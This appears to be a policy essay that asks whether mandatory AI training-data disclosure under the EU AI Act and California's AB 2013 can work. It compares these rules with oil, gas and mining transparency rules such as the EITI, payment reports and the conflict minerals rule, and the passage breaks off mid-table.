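# Can mandatory training-data disclosure work? Evidence from transparency rules for oil, gas and mining

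## Background: two kinds of disclosure rule, and how disclosure is supposed to change conduct

Training-data disclosure rules require companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) models to publish a description of the material their models learned from. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required this of developers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do a wide range of tasks and that other firms can build into their products. A California law, AB 2013, has required something similar of generative AI developers since January 2026. These rules are too new for their own record to settle whether forcing developers to describe their training data achieves anything.

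Disclosure rules for oil, gas and mining are much older than those for training data, and researchers have had two decades to study them. They come in two kinds. Revenue transparency means publishing what extraction companies pay governments and what governments receive. Sourcing transparency means publishing where a product's raw material came from and under what conditions. Training data has something in common with both, because developers pay some suppliers and gather the rest of their material from places that are not apparent from the finished product.

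### Revenue transparency: the EITI and payment reports

The case for revenue transparency starts from the "resource curse". *The STAR Collective EU Report* (Publish What You Pay, 2018) defines this as the tendency of countries rich in oil, gas or minerals to have slower growth, more inequality and weaker institutions than countries with less of them. Secrecy is one suspected cause. If nobody outside the ministry knows what an oil company paid, officials can keep part of the money without anyone noticing.

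The campaign group Global Witness (1999) made this argument about Angola in *A Crude Awakening*. It said that oil companies' refusal to reveal their payments had helped the Angolan elite steal billions of dollars during a civil war, and it called on the companies to "publish what they pay". A coalition of campaigners took the name Publish What You Pay from this phrase, and by June 2003 it had more than 120 member organisations. Global Witness (2003) set out the coalition's demand that stock-market regulators make the reporting of payments a condition of being listed.

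Governments first chose a voluntary approach. In September 2002 the British government launched the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), an international standard that countries choose to join and then apply to the companies on their territory. Its founding text, the *Statement of Principles and Agreed Actions* (2003), came out of a London conference held the day after Global Witness published its demand for compulsory reporting. Participants agreed that public understanding of government revenue and spending could help public debate, that disclosure in a country should involve every extraction company working there, and that disclosure had to respect existing contracts and laws.

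In each member country, a group of officials, companies and civil society organisations oversees the work. Companies report what they paid, the government reports what it received, and someone compares the two sets of figures, which the EITI calls reconciliation. The EITI also periodically assesses each country against its standard, which it calls Validation, and can suspend or remove countries that fall short. The EITI's *Countries* page listed 55 members in March 2026, six of them suspended, along with eight countries that had withdrawn or lost their membership. Those eight included Azerbaijan, Equatorial Guinea and the United States, which had all taken part in the London conference. Members now publish much more than payments. The EITI's *2025 Progress Report* mentions contracts, production and export figures, environmental data and the names of the people who ultimately own the companies.

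Compulsory payment reports, in which companies state each year what they paid governments for oil, gas or minerals, arrived a decade after the EITI. The EU's new Accounting Directive, *Directive 2013/34/EU* (2013), came into force on 20 July 2013, and member states had two years to write it into national law, according to CMS Law-Now's *Transparency in the extractive industry a step closer to reality* (2013). The directive covers large companies and "public-interest entities", which include listed companies, in extraction and in the logging of primary forests. Their reports must include royalties, dividends, bonuses, licence fees and payments for infrastructure. Companies would have to report by project as well as by country, according to the European Commission's *New disclosure requirements for the extractive industry and loggers of primary forests* (2013). Under the EU's Transparency Directive,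 listed companies must publish their reports within six months of the end of the financial year and keep each one public for at least ten years.

The United Kingdom adopted matching regulations in 2014, and Canada's Extractive Sector Transparency Measures Act took effect in 2015. The US Congress had ordered a payment rule earlier, in Section 1504 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, but a court threw out the first version in 2013 (Paul, Weiss, *SEC Adopts Final Disclosure Rules for Resource Extraction Issuers*). The stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), did not adopt a final version until December 2020, when it described greater transparency of payments as the aim Congress had set (SEC 2020). In *Statement on Rules Governing the Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers*, SEC commissioner Lee (2020) described the purpose as "empowering citizens through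 information".

The EITI covers all companies in a country, but only if the country joins. A payment report covers one company in every country where it operates, including those whose governments would never join the EITI, but it leaves out competitors based elsewhere. Neither guarantees that the most important payments are disclosed. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, points out that the EU directives do not cover what companies pay when they buy oil, gas or minerals from a state. In Iraq, government oil sales bring in 91% of oil and gas revenue, according to the EITI.

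### Sourcing transparency: the conflict minerals rule

The Dodd-Frank Act also contains the best-known sourcing rule. Section 1502, the conflict minerals rule, requires companies listed in the United States to report the origin of the tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold in their products. It targets minerals from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and neighboring countries, where armed groups have drawn income from mines and mineral trading. Baik, Even-Tov and colleagues (2024) note that the extraction and trade of African resources have produced conflicts with serious economic and humanitarian consequences.

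These metals end up in ordinary goods. Manufacturers use tantalum, which comes from an ore called coltan, in small electronic components for phones, cars and computers. Schleper and colleagues (2022) put the Congo's share of coltan supply at about 40% in 2019. The metal passes through traders, smelters and several layers of parts makers between the mine and the phone. Smelters melt together ore from many mines, and after that nobody can tell where the metal came from by looking at it.

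The rule requires companies to investigate their supply chains and publish what they find. It does not forbid anyone to buy Congolese minerals, even those whose sale paid for weapons. Legislators have since used this approach widely. *The Information Architecture of Corporate Accountability* describes Section 1502 as an early example of a type of law that now includes the UK Modern Slavery Act of 2015 and the German Supply Chain Act of 2021.

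### What training data is, and who wants to know about it

Developers train an AI model by adjusting a very large set of internal numbers until the model's output fits a set of examples. These examples are its training data, and they can be text, images, sound, video or computer code, depending on the model. Much of the data comes from the web. A crawler, which is a program that visits websites and copies their content, can collect billions of pages. Developers also download public datasets compiled by others, buy licences to collections such as news archives, use what people type or upload to their services, and pay people to write and label examples. Increasingly, they also use synthetic data, which is material generated by another AI model.

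Most developers are therefore at the end of a supply chain, much like a phone maker. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "supply chain" for the network of people and firms that produces data for AI. A public dataset may combine older datasets, each with its own licence terms and crawling history.

Several groups want to know what data an AI model was trained on, for different reasons. Rightsholders, who own copyright or a related right in a work, want to know whether a developer copied it and whether they can claim payment. Private individuals may want to know whether the data includes information about them. Researchers and business customers worry that a model trained on skewed or incomplete data may give skewed results. Some people also want to know about the workers who label data, including what they earn. Shen and colleagues argue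 that lawmakers have tended to lump these aims together, although each calls for different information. For instance, a statement that a dataset contains copyrighted books is of little use to a novelist who wants to know whether it includes a particular book.

### From publication to changed conduct

The usual account of how disclosure changes conduct comes from Fung, Graham and Weil (2007), in *Full Disclosure*, a study of American policies that make organisations publish specific facts for a specific public purpose. The book's term for these policies is "targeted transparency". It describes an "action cycle" with four steps:

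1. An organisation, the discloser, publishes information because the law requires it.
2. Users take the information in, and it changes what they think of the product or the organisation.
3. Users act on it, for example by buying something else, selling shares or organising a protest.
4. The discloser notices and changes what it does.

Car safety ratings are a simple case. The opening chapter, *Governance by Transparency*, explains the reasoning behind a US law on the risk that a vehicle will roll over. Regulators summarized this risk in a rating of one to five stars. The idea was that buyers would choose safer cars, sales of the most top-heavy models would fall, and manufacturers would improve their designs.

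This is an indirect way to regulate. A workplace safety standard specifies how good a machine's guard must be, and a pollution tax charges a firm for each tonne it emits. Under a disclosure rule, the pressure comes from users, whose reactions are hard to predict. Fung, Graham and Weil write that both users and disclosers "are free to take no action at all". An AI developer could therefore comply by describing its careless data collection fully and accurately, without changing how it collects data.

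Fung, Graham and Weil also distinguish a policy that has effects from one that is effective. In their example, if shoppers ignore nutrition labels on cookies, the policy has no effect. If shoppers switch to cookies with less sugar and more saturated fat, the policy has an effect but does not reduce heart disease, which was its purpose. It is effective only if their diets become healthier. The distinction matters for the evidence on oil, gas and mining because reports, downloads and press articles are easy to count, while it is much harder to show that anyone governed or mined differently.

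Convenience matters a lot at the second step. Since 1998, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display a hygiene grade from A to C in the window. Other places put the same inspection results in an online database, which few diners will search before choosing a restaurant. People have limited time and attention, so they use information that reaches them when they are making a choice and is very easy to understand. A yearly spreadsheet of royalty payments does not meet those conditions for most citizens, and neither would a long document about datasets. Both depend on intermediaries such as journalists, campaign groups and lawyers, who have the time and a reason to read them.

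Financial regulators have borrowed the idea. Company reports traditionally serve investors, who want to price shares correctly. The payment reports and the conflict minerals rule use the same reporting system to push companies toward conduct that society prefers, and they rely on pressure from a wider audience. Hummel's diagram in *Corporate Sustainability Reporting and the Cost of Green Compliance* traces a rule's effect through what outsiders know, what they do, the company's results and finally its actions. A second path runs entirely inside the company, which must collect facts about itself to write the report, and whose managers may act on what they learn. A developer that has to list its datasets for the first time could discover one that creates a legal risk.

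Such rules are hard to evaluate. To show that conduct changed, a researcher needs to know what it was like before the rule, and often the rule exists because nobody outside the company knew. Researchers can sometimes use a substitute measure from another source, though it is less accurate.

The cycle also assumes that the discloser is the party whose conduct should change. That is true of restaurants and car makers, but it fits payment reports poorly. The oil company publishes the figures, while the conduct at issue is largely the government's, so citizens have to use a company's figures to put pressure on a government. Under the conflict minerals rule, an electronics firm files the report, but the conduct at issue is several steps up the supply chain, among people the firm may never have dealt with. Training-data rules are more like the restaurant case, since the developer that publishes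 the summary also decides what to collect. If disclosure has done little in mining, part of the reason may be that the discloser is not the party whose conduct is at issue, and the result would then apply less directly to AI.

Even a short route works only if users have some power. Harvard Kennedy School's *Does Transparency Improve Governance* summarises a review of 16 experiments on transparency in public services and development, which found better results where people could switch providers or where officials were willing to act. ECGI's *What to expect from sustainability disclosures* (2025) reviews a lecture in which the accounting scholar Christian Leuz argued that good data will not change the behaviour of companies whose incentives stay the same. A novelist cannot withdraw a book from a model already trained on it, so any power she has comes from suing or from bargaining over the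 next licence.

### How the two fields correspond

The parts of the two fields match up roughly as follows.

| Role | Oil, gas and mining | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Payer | Extraction company | Developer that buys a licence |
| Payee | Government | Publisher or other rightsholder |
| Place of origin | Mine | Website, archive or user account |
| Point where sources mix | Smelter | Dataset supplier |
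| Maker of the final product | Electronics or car company | Model developer |
| Published document | Payment report or conflict minerals report | EU public summary or AB 2013 summary |
| Hoped-for users | Citizens, campaigners, investors, customers | Rightsholders, individuals, researchers, customers |

The match is closest in the middle rows. A dataset supplier, like a smelter, takes in material from many places and passes on a product whose origins are hard to trace. The top rows apply only to data that developers pay for.

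Training data differs from oil, gas and minerals in two ways that matter throughout this comparison. The first is that data can be copied without being used up. A tonne of ore that goes to one smelter cannot go to another, so an inspector can compare what a mine produced with what its buyers received. A web page stays in place however many crawlers copy it, so its owner has no loss that would show up in an inventory. The same text may also reach a developer from several sources at once, such as the original site, a copy on another site and a public dataset. Blocking one source therefore does not keep the text out, and a developer that names one may also have used the others.

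The other difference is that a payment is recorded twice. The company records money going out and the treasury records money coming in, and a gap between the two is a reason to ask questions. Trade is also recorded at both ends. Cameroon declared gold exports of 22 kg for 2023, while the United Arab Emirates recorded more than 15 tonnes of gold arriving from Cameroon, nearly 700 times as much. *L'ITIE lance son sommet à Bruxelles sur la transparence des ressources naturelles* (Cambier, 2026) reports these figures from an EITI study. The gap does not show who hid the gold, and some of the gold may have come from neighbouring countries, but the gap was visible only because the United Arab Emirates kept its own records.

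Licensed data has this property too, since buyer and seller each hold a copy of the contract. Crawled data mostly lacks it, because only the developer has a complete record of what it used. A website's server may log a crawler's visit, but the log can't show whether the page ended up in a training set, and a developer that got the page from someone else's dataset won't appear in the log at all.

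## What the EU and California require AI developers to publish

Outsiders therefore depend largely on legally required disclosures to learn about crawled data. Neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish the data itself or a list of the works in it, and Shen and colleagues class the items in both laws as descriptions of data rather than access to it. The EU provides a form with fixed fields and numerical thresholds, while California lists twelve topics and doesn't specify how much detail developers must give.

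### The EU duty

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning the company that puts it on the EU market, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content. The provider must follow a template from the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. According to Recital 107, in the Act's explanatory preamble, the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed". It should help people with legitimate interests, including copyright holders, to enforce their rights, while taking account of trade secrets. For example, a provider could list the main datasets and explain other sources in prose.

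Rightsholders want to know whether particular works were used for training, while developers want to hide their choice of data from competitors. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) appeared on 24 July, nine days before the duty to publish a summary took effect. It does not require developers to list individual works, which the Commission reasoned would go beyond a "summary".

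Developers publish the same document for every group mentioned in the notice. Besides rightsholders, the notice lists three groups of intended users: individuals, researchers, and firms that build on a model. It also mentions customers and competitors, who may want to know whether a developer trained on their data or on the output of their models.

The duty covers both open-source and commercial models, and every stage of training, including later adjustments to how a model responds. Documents that a finished model looks up while answering a question are exempt, unless the model is also trained on them.

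### The template, field by field

The form starts with the developer's name and contact details, the exact versions of the model, and the date each one reached the EU market. If the developer built the model by modifying someone else's, it must name the original and link to that model's summary.

The developer next reports the kinds of data, which the template calls modalities, and their sizes. It ticks text, image, audio, video or "other" and chooses one of three size bands for each of the four named kinds. Text is measured in tokens, the words and word fragments into which a model splits it, and the bands are under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. The top of the middle band is therefore 10,000 times the bottom. The bands for images divide at 1 million and 1 billion images, and those for audio and video at 10,000 and 1 million hours. The developer also describes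 the types of content and the languages, and gives the date it last collected data. It does not have to reveal the proportions in which it mixed its sources.

The core of the form is the list of sources, and the detail required varies a great deal from one kind to another.

**Public datasets** are collections that someone else compiled and anyone can download for free. The developer must name and link to the "large" ones. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data the developer used in a given modality, measured after filtering. The developer may not split a dataset to get under the threshold. Smaller datasets need only a general description.

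Developers disclose the least detail about **licensed data**. A developer states whether it has commercial licences from rightsholders or their representatives and ticks which types of content they cover, but gives no names, amounts or prices. The Commission reasons that rightsholders already know about the agreements they are party to. That doesn't help a publisher negotiating its first licence, which would like to know who else has one. By contrast, the EU's payment rules require an oil company to publish its royalties and licence fees for each project.

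**Other private datasets** include those a developer gets from data brokers without a licence from the rightsholders. The developer names the main ones only if they are already publicly known. Otherwise, it describes their modality, languages and the nature of their content, such as whether they include personal data or copyrighted works.

**Scraped data** is what crawlers run by the developer or on its behalf collected from the web. This is the most detailed part of the form. The developer names its crawlers and explains their purpose and how they handle paywalls, passwords and robots.txt files, in which a site's owner states which crawlers may visit. It also gives the collection period, describes the kinds of website and lists the top 10% of domain names (such as example.com) by the size of the content scraped. Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is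 lower, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms. The Commission recommends that developers answer rightsholders who ask about unlisted domains, but this is voluntary.

For **user data**, the developer answers yes or no on whether it trained on conversations with its AI models and whether it trained on data from its other products, such as email or social media. If either answer is yes, it describes the services and ticks the modalities of the data.

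For **synthetic data**, the developer must name any general-purpose models on the market that generated it. The developer must also describe any other models it used, including its own unreleased ones, and sometimes their training data. Without this provision, a developer could train one model on data it didn't want to disclose, train a second on the first one's output, and report only synthetic data for the second.

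**Other sources** are a catch-all for material such as books the developer scanned itself and examples written by paid workers. The developer only has to describe this material in prose.

The last part of the form covers how the developer handled the data. EU copyright law allows automated analysis of works that a developer can lawfully access, unless the rightsholder has opted out. The developer must describe what it did to respect these opt-outs and state whether it has signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. It must also describe in general terms how it removed illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* (2025) objects that one sentence about "appropriate state-of-the-art filtering mechanisms" would technically satisfy this requirement. Open Future, a policy organisation, had drafted a more demanding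 template with the Mozilla Foundation.

### A worked example

Suppose a large company trains a model called Heron on 9 trillion tokens of text. Both the model and the figures are invented.

| Source of text | Tokens | What the public summary must show |
|---|---|---|
| Public web collection | 3.5 trillion | Name and link |
| Public code collection | 300 billion | Name and link |
| Public collection of academic papers | 100 billion | General description |
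| Public book collection | 60 billion | General description |
| Public forum archive | 40 billion | General description |
| Licensed news archive | 200 billion | "Yes" and a tick for text |
| Little-known dataset from a broker | 300 billion | General description |
| Company's own crawl of 2 million domains | 4 trillion | 200,000 domain names and a description |
| Conversations with users | 100 billion | "Yes", the service and a tick for text |
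| Output of a rival's model | 400 billion | Name of the rival's model |

The public datasets total 4 trillion tokens, so the 3% threshold is 120 billion. The books, at 60 billion tokens, fall below it. That is about 500,000 novels at roughly 120,000 tokens each, and their authors would learn only that Heron's training data included some public dataset containing books.

The threshold also rises with the total amount of public data. Without the web collection, the company would have 500 billion tokens of public data and a threshold of 15 billion, so it would have to name all four remaining datasets. Adding one very large dataset therefore lets a developer leave smaller ones unnamed, even though it used just as much of them.

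The web collection creates a different gap, because the template treats copies of the web compiled by others, such as the non-profit Common Crawl, as public datasets. The developer has to name the collection but not list its domains, so a newspaper might be missing from Heron's domain list even though its articles were in the training data. Because the collection is named and public, the newspaper could download it and search for its articles. But if Heron's developer used only part of the collection, the summary would give only the general approach to choosing that part, so the newspaper could not be sure that its articles were used.

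The company's list leaves out 1.8 million of the domains that the company crawled itself. Large sites tend to hold a large share of the text, so the listed tenth could account for most of what the company scraped. The missing domains would be the small ones, such as personal blogs and local newspaper sites. The list also gives only main domain names, so a novelist's blog on a hosting service would appear only under the service's name.

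If Heron's developer were a small firm, it would name only 1,000 domains, or one in 2,000, because 5% would be 100,000 and the lower figure applies. The 1,000 limit applies to any small firm that crawls more than 20,000 domains, which is not many for a web crawl. A footnote in the Commission's notice gives the choice as 5% or 1,000 without stating which applies, but the form specifies whichever is lower.

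### What the 10% rule leaves open

Heron uses only text. The 10% rule is ambiguous for a model that is also trained on images or video, because the developer must choose the top domains "in a representative manner across all modalities where applicable". Open Future points out that this could require a separate list for each modality or a single combined one. In a combined list, sites with a lot of text might displace the sites that supplied the images.

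The template also does not define "size". Suppose a developer scrapes 300 photographs of 500 kilobytes each from a photographer's website, and 20,000 articles of 5 kilobytes each from a local newspaper. The photographer's site is larger in bytes, at 150 megabytes to 100, but the newspaper has far more items. If the cut-off falls between them, the developer's choice of measure determines which one appears on the list. Open Future fears that companies will choose whatever keeps their disclosures smallest.

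The template also doesn't make clear whether a domain's size is measured before or after filtering. It specifies the size after filtering for public datasets, but for domains it refers only to the content scraped. Developers often discard much of what they crawl, so ranking domains by size before filtering could give quite different results from ranking them after.

Open Future and Mozilla had proposed a weighted list of the top 5% or 100,000 domains for each modality. For Heron's text, this would have produced 100,000 names, half as many as the Commission's adopted rule for large companies. But their version would have guaranteed separate lists for images and video.

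### Dates, updates and fines

For models that reached the EU market on or after 2 August 2025, the developer must publish the summary by the time of release. It must post the summary prominently on its website and alongside the model wherever it distributes the model publicly. For models already on the market before that date, the deadline is 2 August 2027. Open Future notes that this gave two extra years to the systems that dominated the market in 2025, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini. It also warns that companies could extend the delay by presenting new releases as updates to old models.

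Developers of these older models may omit information that they cannot find despite their best efforts, or that would be a disproportionate burden to retrieve, but they must state what is missing and explain why. Developers of newer models do not have this allowance, presumably because they knew what records they would need.

A developer that trains a model further on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes it. A company that modifies someone else's model and becomes the provider of the modified version describes only the data it added. A reader who wants to know about all the data used to train a model may therefore have to follow links through several summaries, and the oldest may have gaps.

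The AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, as scheduled (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office may check whether a developer filled in the template correctly, but it will not check work by work whether particular content is in the training data.

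The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed many of the obligations for high-risk AI systems and expanded the AI Office's powers. *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, lists no change to the training-data summary among the main effects. The Commission had reserved the right to revise the summary template before enforcement began, but no new version had appeared by early December 2026. The disclosure rules could still change through copyright law. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) responds to a Commission consultation on how to improve creators' pay while making it easier for AI developers to use protected content.

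### California's twelve items

AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems and services released since 1 January 2022 and available to the California public, whether free or paid. The developer must post documentation on its website, and must do so again before each new release or substantial modification. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of the datasets. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 2013* (2024), this has to cover at least the following:

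1. The sources or owners of the datasets.
2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose.
3. The number of data points, which can be a general range.
4. The types of data points: the labels, or the general characteristics of unlabelled data.
5. Whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain.
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets.
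7. Whether they include personal information.
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers that does not identify anyone.
9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose.
10. The period of data collection, and whether collection is continuing.
11. The dates when the developer first used the datasets.
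12. Whether the developer used synthetic data, or still does.

The law exempts systems whose only purpose is security or flying aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies. It also leaves out systems that a company develops only for its affiliates or for a hospital's medical staff.

Some of California's requirements go further on paper than the EU template. Developers must include the sources or owners of their datasets, with no 3% threshold and no exception for licensed data. In practice, much depends on how a developer interprets "high-level summary", which the law does not define. Several items also begin with "whether", so Heron's developer could answer yes to items 5, 6 and 7 without stating which datasets contain copyrighted works, which it licensed, or whose personal information it used.

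In *Scouting the battlefield*, a lawyer's analysis of the law, Haas (2025) similarly points out that, under the first item, a developer might name a data broker as its source without saying what the broker supplied. Haas nevertheless expects courts to lean towards fuller disclosure, because the legislature clearly wanted transparency. He adds that the twelve items are a minimum, so a plaintiff could argue that a developer should have published more.

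The law is also unclear about companies that adapt an existing model. Its definition of "developer" includes anyone who substantially modifies a system for public use, and Haas concludes that a business that does so has to comply. But according to a legislative analysis reproduced by CalMatters, the law was intended to apply only to the original developer, even if someone else trains the system further.

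### How the California bill became narrower

The bill that Assembly Member Irwin introduced in January 2024 covered all AI, not just generative systems, and required "a description of each dataset" (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2024). That version listed only a handful of required disclosures. By late April the bill had nearly all of the final twelve, some in a stricter form. Developers would have had to provide sample values from each dataset, describe any cleaning, and make the same disclosures about the original datasets if they had merged any.

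A few days later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2013* (2024), an analysis written for the hearing on 30 April, warned that facts about a dataset that might be harmless separately could together let competitors work out exactly what a developer had used. Its crucial proposal was to replace "a description of each dataset" with "a high-level summary of the datasets". Because "datasets" is plural, a developer can now argue that one summary of them all is enough.

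The Senate narrowed the bill further:

- It limited the law to generative AI.
- It allowed ranges in place of exact numbers.
- It dropped the sample values.
- It reduced the description of cleaning to whether there had been any and why.
- It removed the requirement to report on the originals of merged datasets.

The last of these cuts may matter most for tracing data. Merging datasets can hide where the data came from, just as smelting can hide the origin of metal, and the earlier text would have required developers to look into the sources of a merged dataset.

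The Senate did make the bill stricter in one respect. The June version had allowed developers of older systems to rely on "information reasonably available" and, if they found nothing, to explain how they had searched. The August version deleted this provision, so California has no equivalent of the EU's allowance for missing information. The narrower bill passed the Senate by 38 votes to 0 and the Assembly by 75 to 0, and the governor signed it on 28 September 2024.

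No version of AB 2013 named an enforcer or set a penalty, whereas developers in Europe know who will check their summaries and what the maximum fine is. The Assembly committee expected enforcement through California's Unfair Competition Law, a general statute on business practices. Industry groups asked for an explicit ban on private lawsuits, but the committee saw no need for one. Haas infers that private parties can sue. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, thinks the state's Attorney General would probably decide whether to enforce the law. As of January 2026, the Attorney General had issued no guidance on how detailed a summary must be.

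### Objections from both sides

Creators' groups thought the EU had conceded too much. The European Federation of Journalists complained in *European Commission caves in to Big Tech to the detriment of authors* (2025) that the 10% rule leaves authors without the evidence they need to sue. Hanna Möllers of the German journalists' association DJV said the AI Office was "giving authors stones instead of bread". A coalition of European creators called the outcome a betrayal of the AI Act's objectives.

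The template has no general option to withhold a required answer as a trade secret, so the federation's further claim, that companies can get around their obligations by invoking trade secrets, is not quite right. The Commission protected trade secrets when it decided what information the template would not require. A developer can therefore keep its licensing partners secret without having to justify it to anyone, which leaves a rightsholder with no refusal to challenge.

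Open Future was less hostile. It saw its own work reflected in the template's categories of data and in the inclusion of every stage of training. But it objected that the template required too little detail, which it blamed on industry lobbying and growing support in Brussels for simpler rules.

In California, the privacy group Oakland Privacy supported the bill but warned that, without rules on presentation, developers could publish documents so technical that only a trained engineer could use them. The legislature did not add such rules.

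Developers and other businesses objected that the bill would cost too much and reveal too much. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2013* (2024), a coalition including the trade group TechNet wanted it to cover only high-risk systems, arguing that disclosures about low-risk ones would burden companies for little public benefit. The California Chamber of Commerce also questioned whether knowing the training data would help anyone judge how well a model performs a given task. That is a fair criticism of Irwin's main argument, that consumers would use the information to compare products. It applies less to artists and writers, who want to know what a developer took from them regardless of how well the model works.

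The Chamber's other main concern was trade secrets. It argued that skill in selecting data helps distinguish one developer from another, and the Assembly committee partly accepted this argument and proposed the "high-level summary" in response. But the final law has no trade-secret exemption, as Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) points out. xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, has since challenged the law in court, partly on trade-secret grounds.

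## How detailed a disclosure must be to be useful

The dispute over how much AI developers should reveal has a precedent in oil and mining, where companies, campaigners and regulators argued for about a decade over how to define "project". Companies report their payments by project, so the definition determines how finely the figures are broken down. A national total is enough to show how much a country earns from mining, but a district that is owed a share of one mine's royalty needs the figure for that mine.

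### Why a national total is not enough

Suppose a country's law gives each district 20% of the royalties from mines on its land. A hypothetical copper mine, Tarn, sells $400 million of copper in a year and pays the treasury a 5% royalty, or $20 million. The district should receive $4 million, but the treasury sends only $2.5 million. The district's chance of noticing the shortfall depends on which figure it can see.

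| Figure published | Royalties | What the district can work out |
|---|---|---|
| National total | $300 million | All mining districts together should get $60 million |
| Total for Tarn's owner, which has three mines | $65 million | Three districts should share $13 million |
| Owner's total for Tarn's province, which has two of them | $45 million | Two districts should share $9 million |
| Tarn alone | $20 million | This district should get $4 million |

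Only the figure for Tarn exposes the missing $1.5 million. Even that figure doesn't show whether the company paid the right royalty. If its contract set a rate of 6%, it owed $24 million, and the district lost another $800,000. Someone would need the contract and the value of the copper sold to see that.

The EITI's current standard requires most of this information. Countries must break down payments by project, company, government body and type of payment. They must also publish the value of production, by project where that figure is available. Where a law shares revenue with local governments, the country must publish the formula and any gap between what each local government was due and what it got, so Tarn's district would not have to do the calculation itself.

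Project figures are often fairly easy to produce, because governments usually charge royalties, bonuses and licence fees under a particular contract or licence and record the receipts in the same way. According to EITI guidance, some government agencies said that reporting by project would be easier for them than reporting totals. The main exception is corporate income tax, which governments generally charge on a company's whole business, so companies can report it as one figure. Some governments also lack suitable records. Mongolia, for example, found no legal obstacle to project reporting, but its reporting system could not split the data finely enough.

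Detailed figures can still mislead if companies count differently. In its 2018 report, BP reported the government's entire share of production from each joint venture, including its partners' portions. Equinor reported only its own portion where another company ran the venture. Anyone who added the two companies' figures for the same oil field would count some of the oil twice.

### The fight over the word "project"

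The EITI defines a project as the activities governed by a single contract, licence, lease or similar agreement that creates an obligation to pay the government. Several agreements can count as one project if they have similar terms and cover closely linked operations in the same area. The European Union's 2013 directive has almost the same definition. An early draft defined a project by the units a company uses in its internal management reports, so how much each company disclosed would have depended on its own bookkeeping. Anneli Jäätteenmäki, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, proposed using contracts and licences instead, as recorded in Parltrack's *Amendments of Anneli Jäätteenmäki related to 2011/0308(COD)*.

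The EITI's board decided to require figures for each project while American industry groups were still suing over the first US payment rule. The decision had little effect for several years, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Contract, Environment, Gender, Project and Commodity Sales Data Among New Disclosure Requirements*. The EITI then adopted the contract-based definition of a project for financial years ending on or after 31 December 2018.

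The United States requires less detail. The SEC's *Disclosure of Payments by Resource Extraction Issuers* (2021) defines a project by the type of resource, the method of extraction and the state or province. A company working near Timika in Indonesia gives its location only as the province, Papua. If Tarn's owner were listed only in the United States, it could report its two copper mines in the same province together, and the district would see the $45 million in the third row of the table. The rule does require companies to name each local government they pay directly, but Tarn's royalty goes to the treasury.

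The SEC had required contract-level figures in 2016, but Congress overturned that rule and barred the agency from adopting one that was substantially the same. The SEC thought it could make the new rule different enough either by publishing the figures without company names or by defining projects more broadly. It chose the broader definition because, without names, nobody could tell apart similar operations in the same province.

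This choice reflected a disagreement about what the figures were for. Campaigners wanted to check whether each project had paid what it owed and whether local communities had received their share. The SEC decided that Congress mainly wanted citizens to hold governments to account for how they spent the money. It added that nobody could detect an underpaid royalty without also seeing the contract. That is true of Tarn, but it is a weak reason for withholding the payment figure, since some countries publish contracts. The SEC also suggested that readers could work out a local share by adding up all the payments to a national government and applying the percentage in its revenue-sharing law. This might work for a province entitled to a share of the national total, but not for a district whose share depends on one mine.

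Companies that opposed the contract-based definition mainly worried about competitors. Suppose an oil company's geologists conclude that an area is richer than anyone else believes, and the company pays an unusually large bonus for the first block. Rivals who see the payment can guess why and bid more for neighboring blocks. The American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's main trade group, complained in *New SEC transparency rule puts America at competitive disadvantage* (2016) that American firms would have to reveal such information while foreign rivals did not. It later argued that rivals could work out valuations even from figures for whole provinces, by comparing one year with the next.

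But the industry was divided. According to MLex's *Oil, gas, mining companies ask SEC to broaden disclosure proposal*, BP told the SEC that adopting the contract-level approach used in Europe and Canada would avoid commercial harm. BP and Total already reported this way and wanted their competitors to face the same rules, so their support was partly self-interested. Even so, their support is hard to reconcile with the idea that contract-level figures reveal a company's most valuable secrets.

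By the time the SEC adopted its final rule, it accepted that experience in Europe and Canada pointed to lower costs and less competitive harm than it had predicted in 2016. Oxfam America and EarthRights International told the SEC that reviews by other regulators had found no material competitive effects. Some harm could have gone undetected, because a company that loses an auction can rarely show which information helped its rival. To reduce the risk without hiding payments permanently, the SEC lets companies delay reporting payments for exploration, the stage when rivals probably have the most to learn.

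### Five levels of detail for training data

Shen and colleagues ask the equivalent question about AI: what is the least a developer could disclose that would serve each purpose? They distinguish five levels of disclosure:

1. **Dataset description** covers the size and sources of the data, how the developer cleaned it, and whether it includes personal, copyrighted or synthetic material.
2. **Supply-chain description** covers who collected the data and when, whether people consented, what licences and contracts apply, and who labelled the data and for what pay.
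3. **Membership access** lets someone submit a web page, book or other document and get a yes or no on whether it is in the training data.
4. **Partial access** provides some of the data, such as a sample.
5. **Full access** provides all of it.

Their mapping of purposes to levels, slightly condensed, is as follows.

| What someone wants | Least disclosure that would serve |
|---|---|
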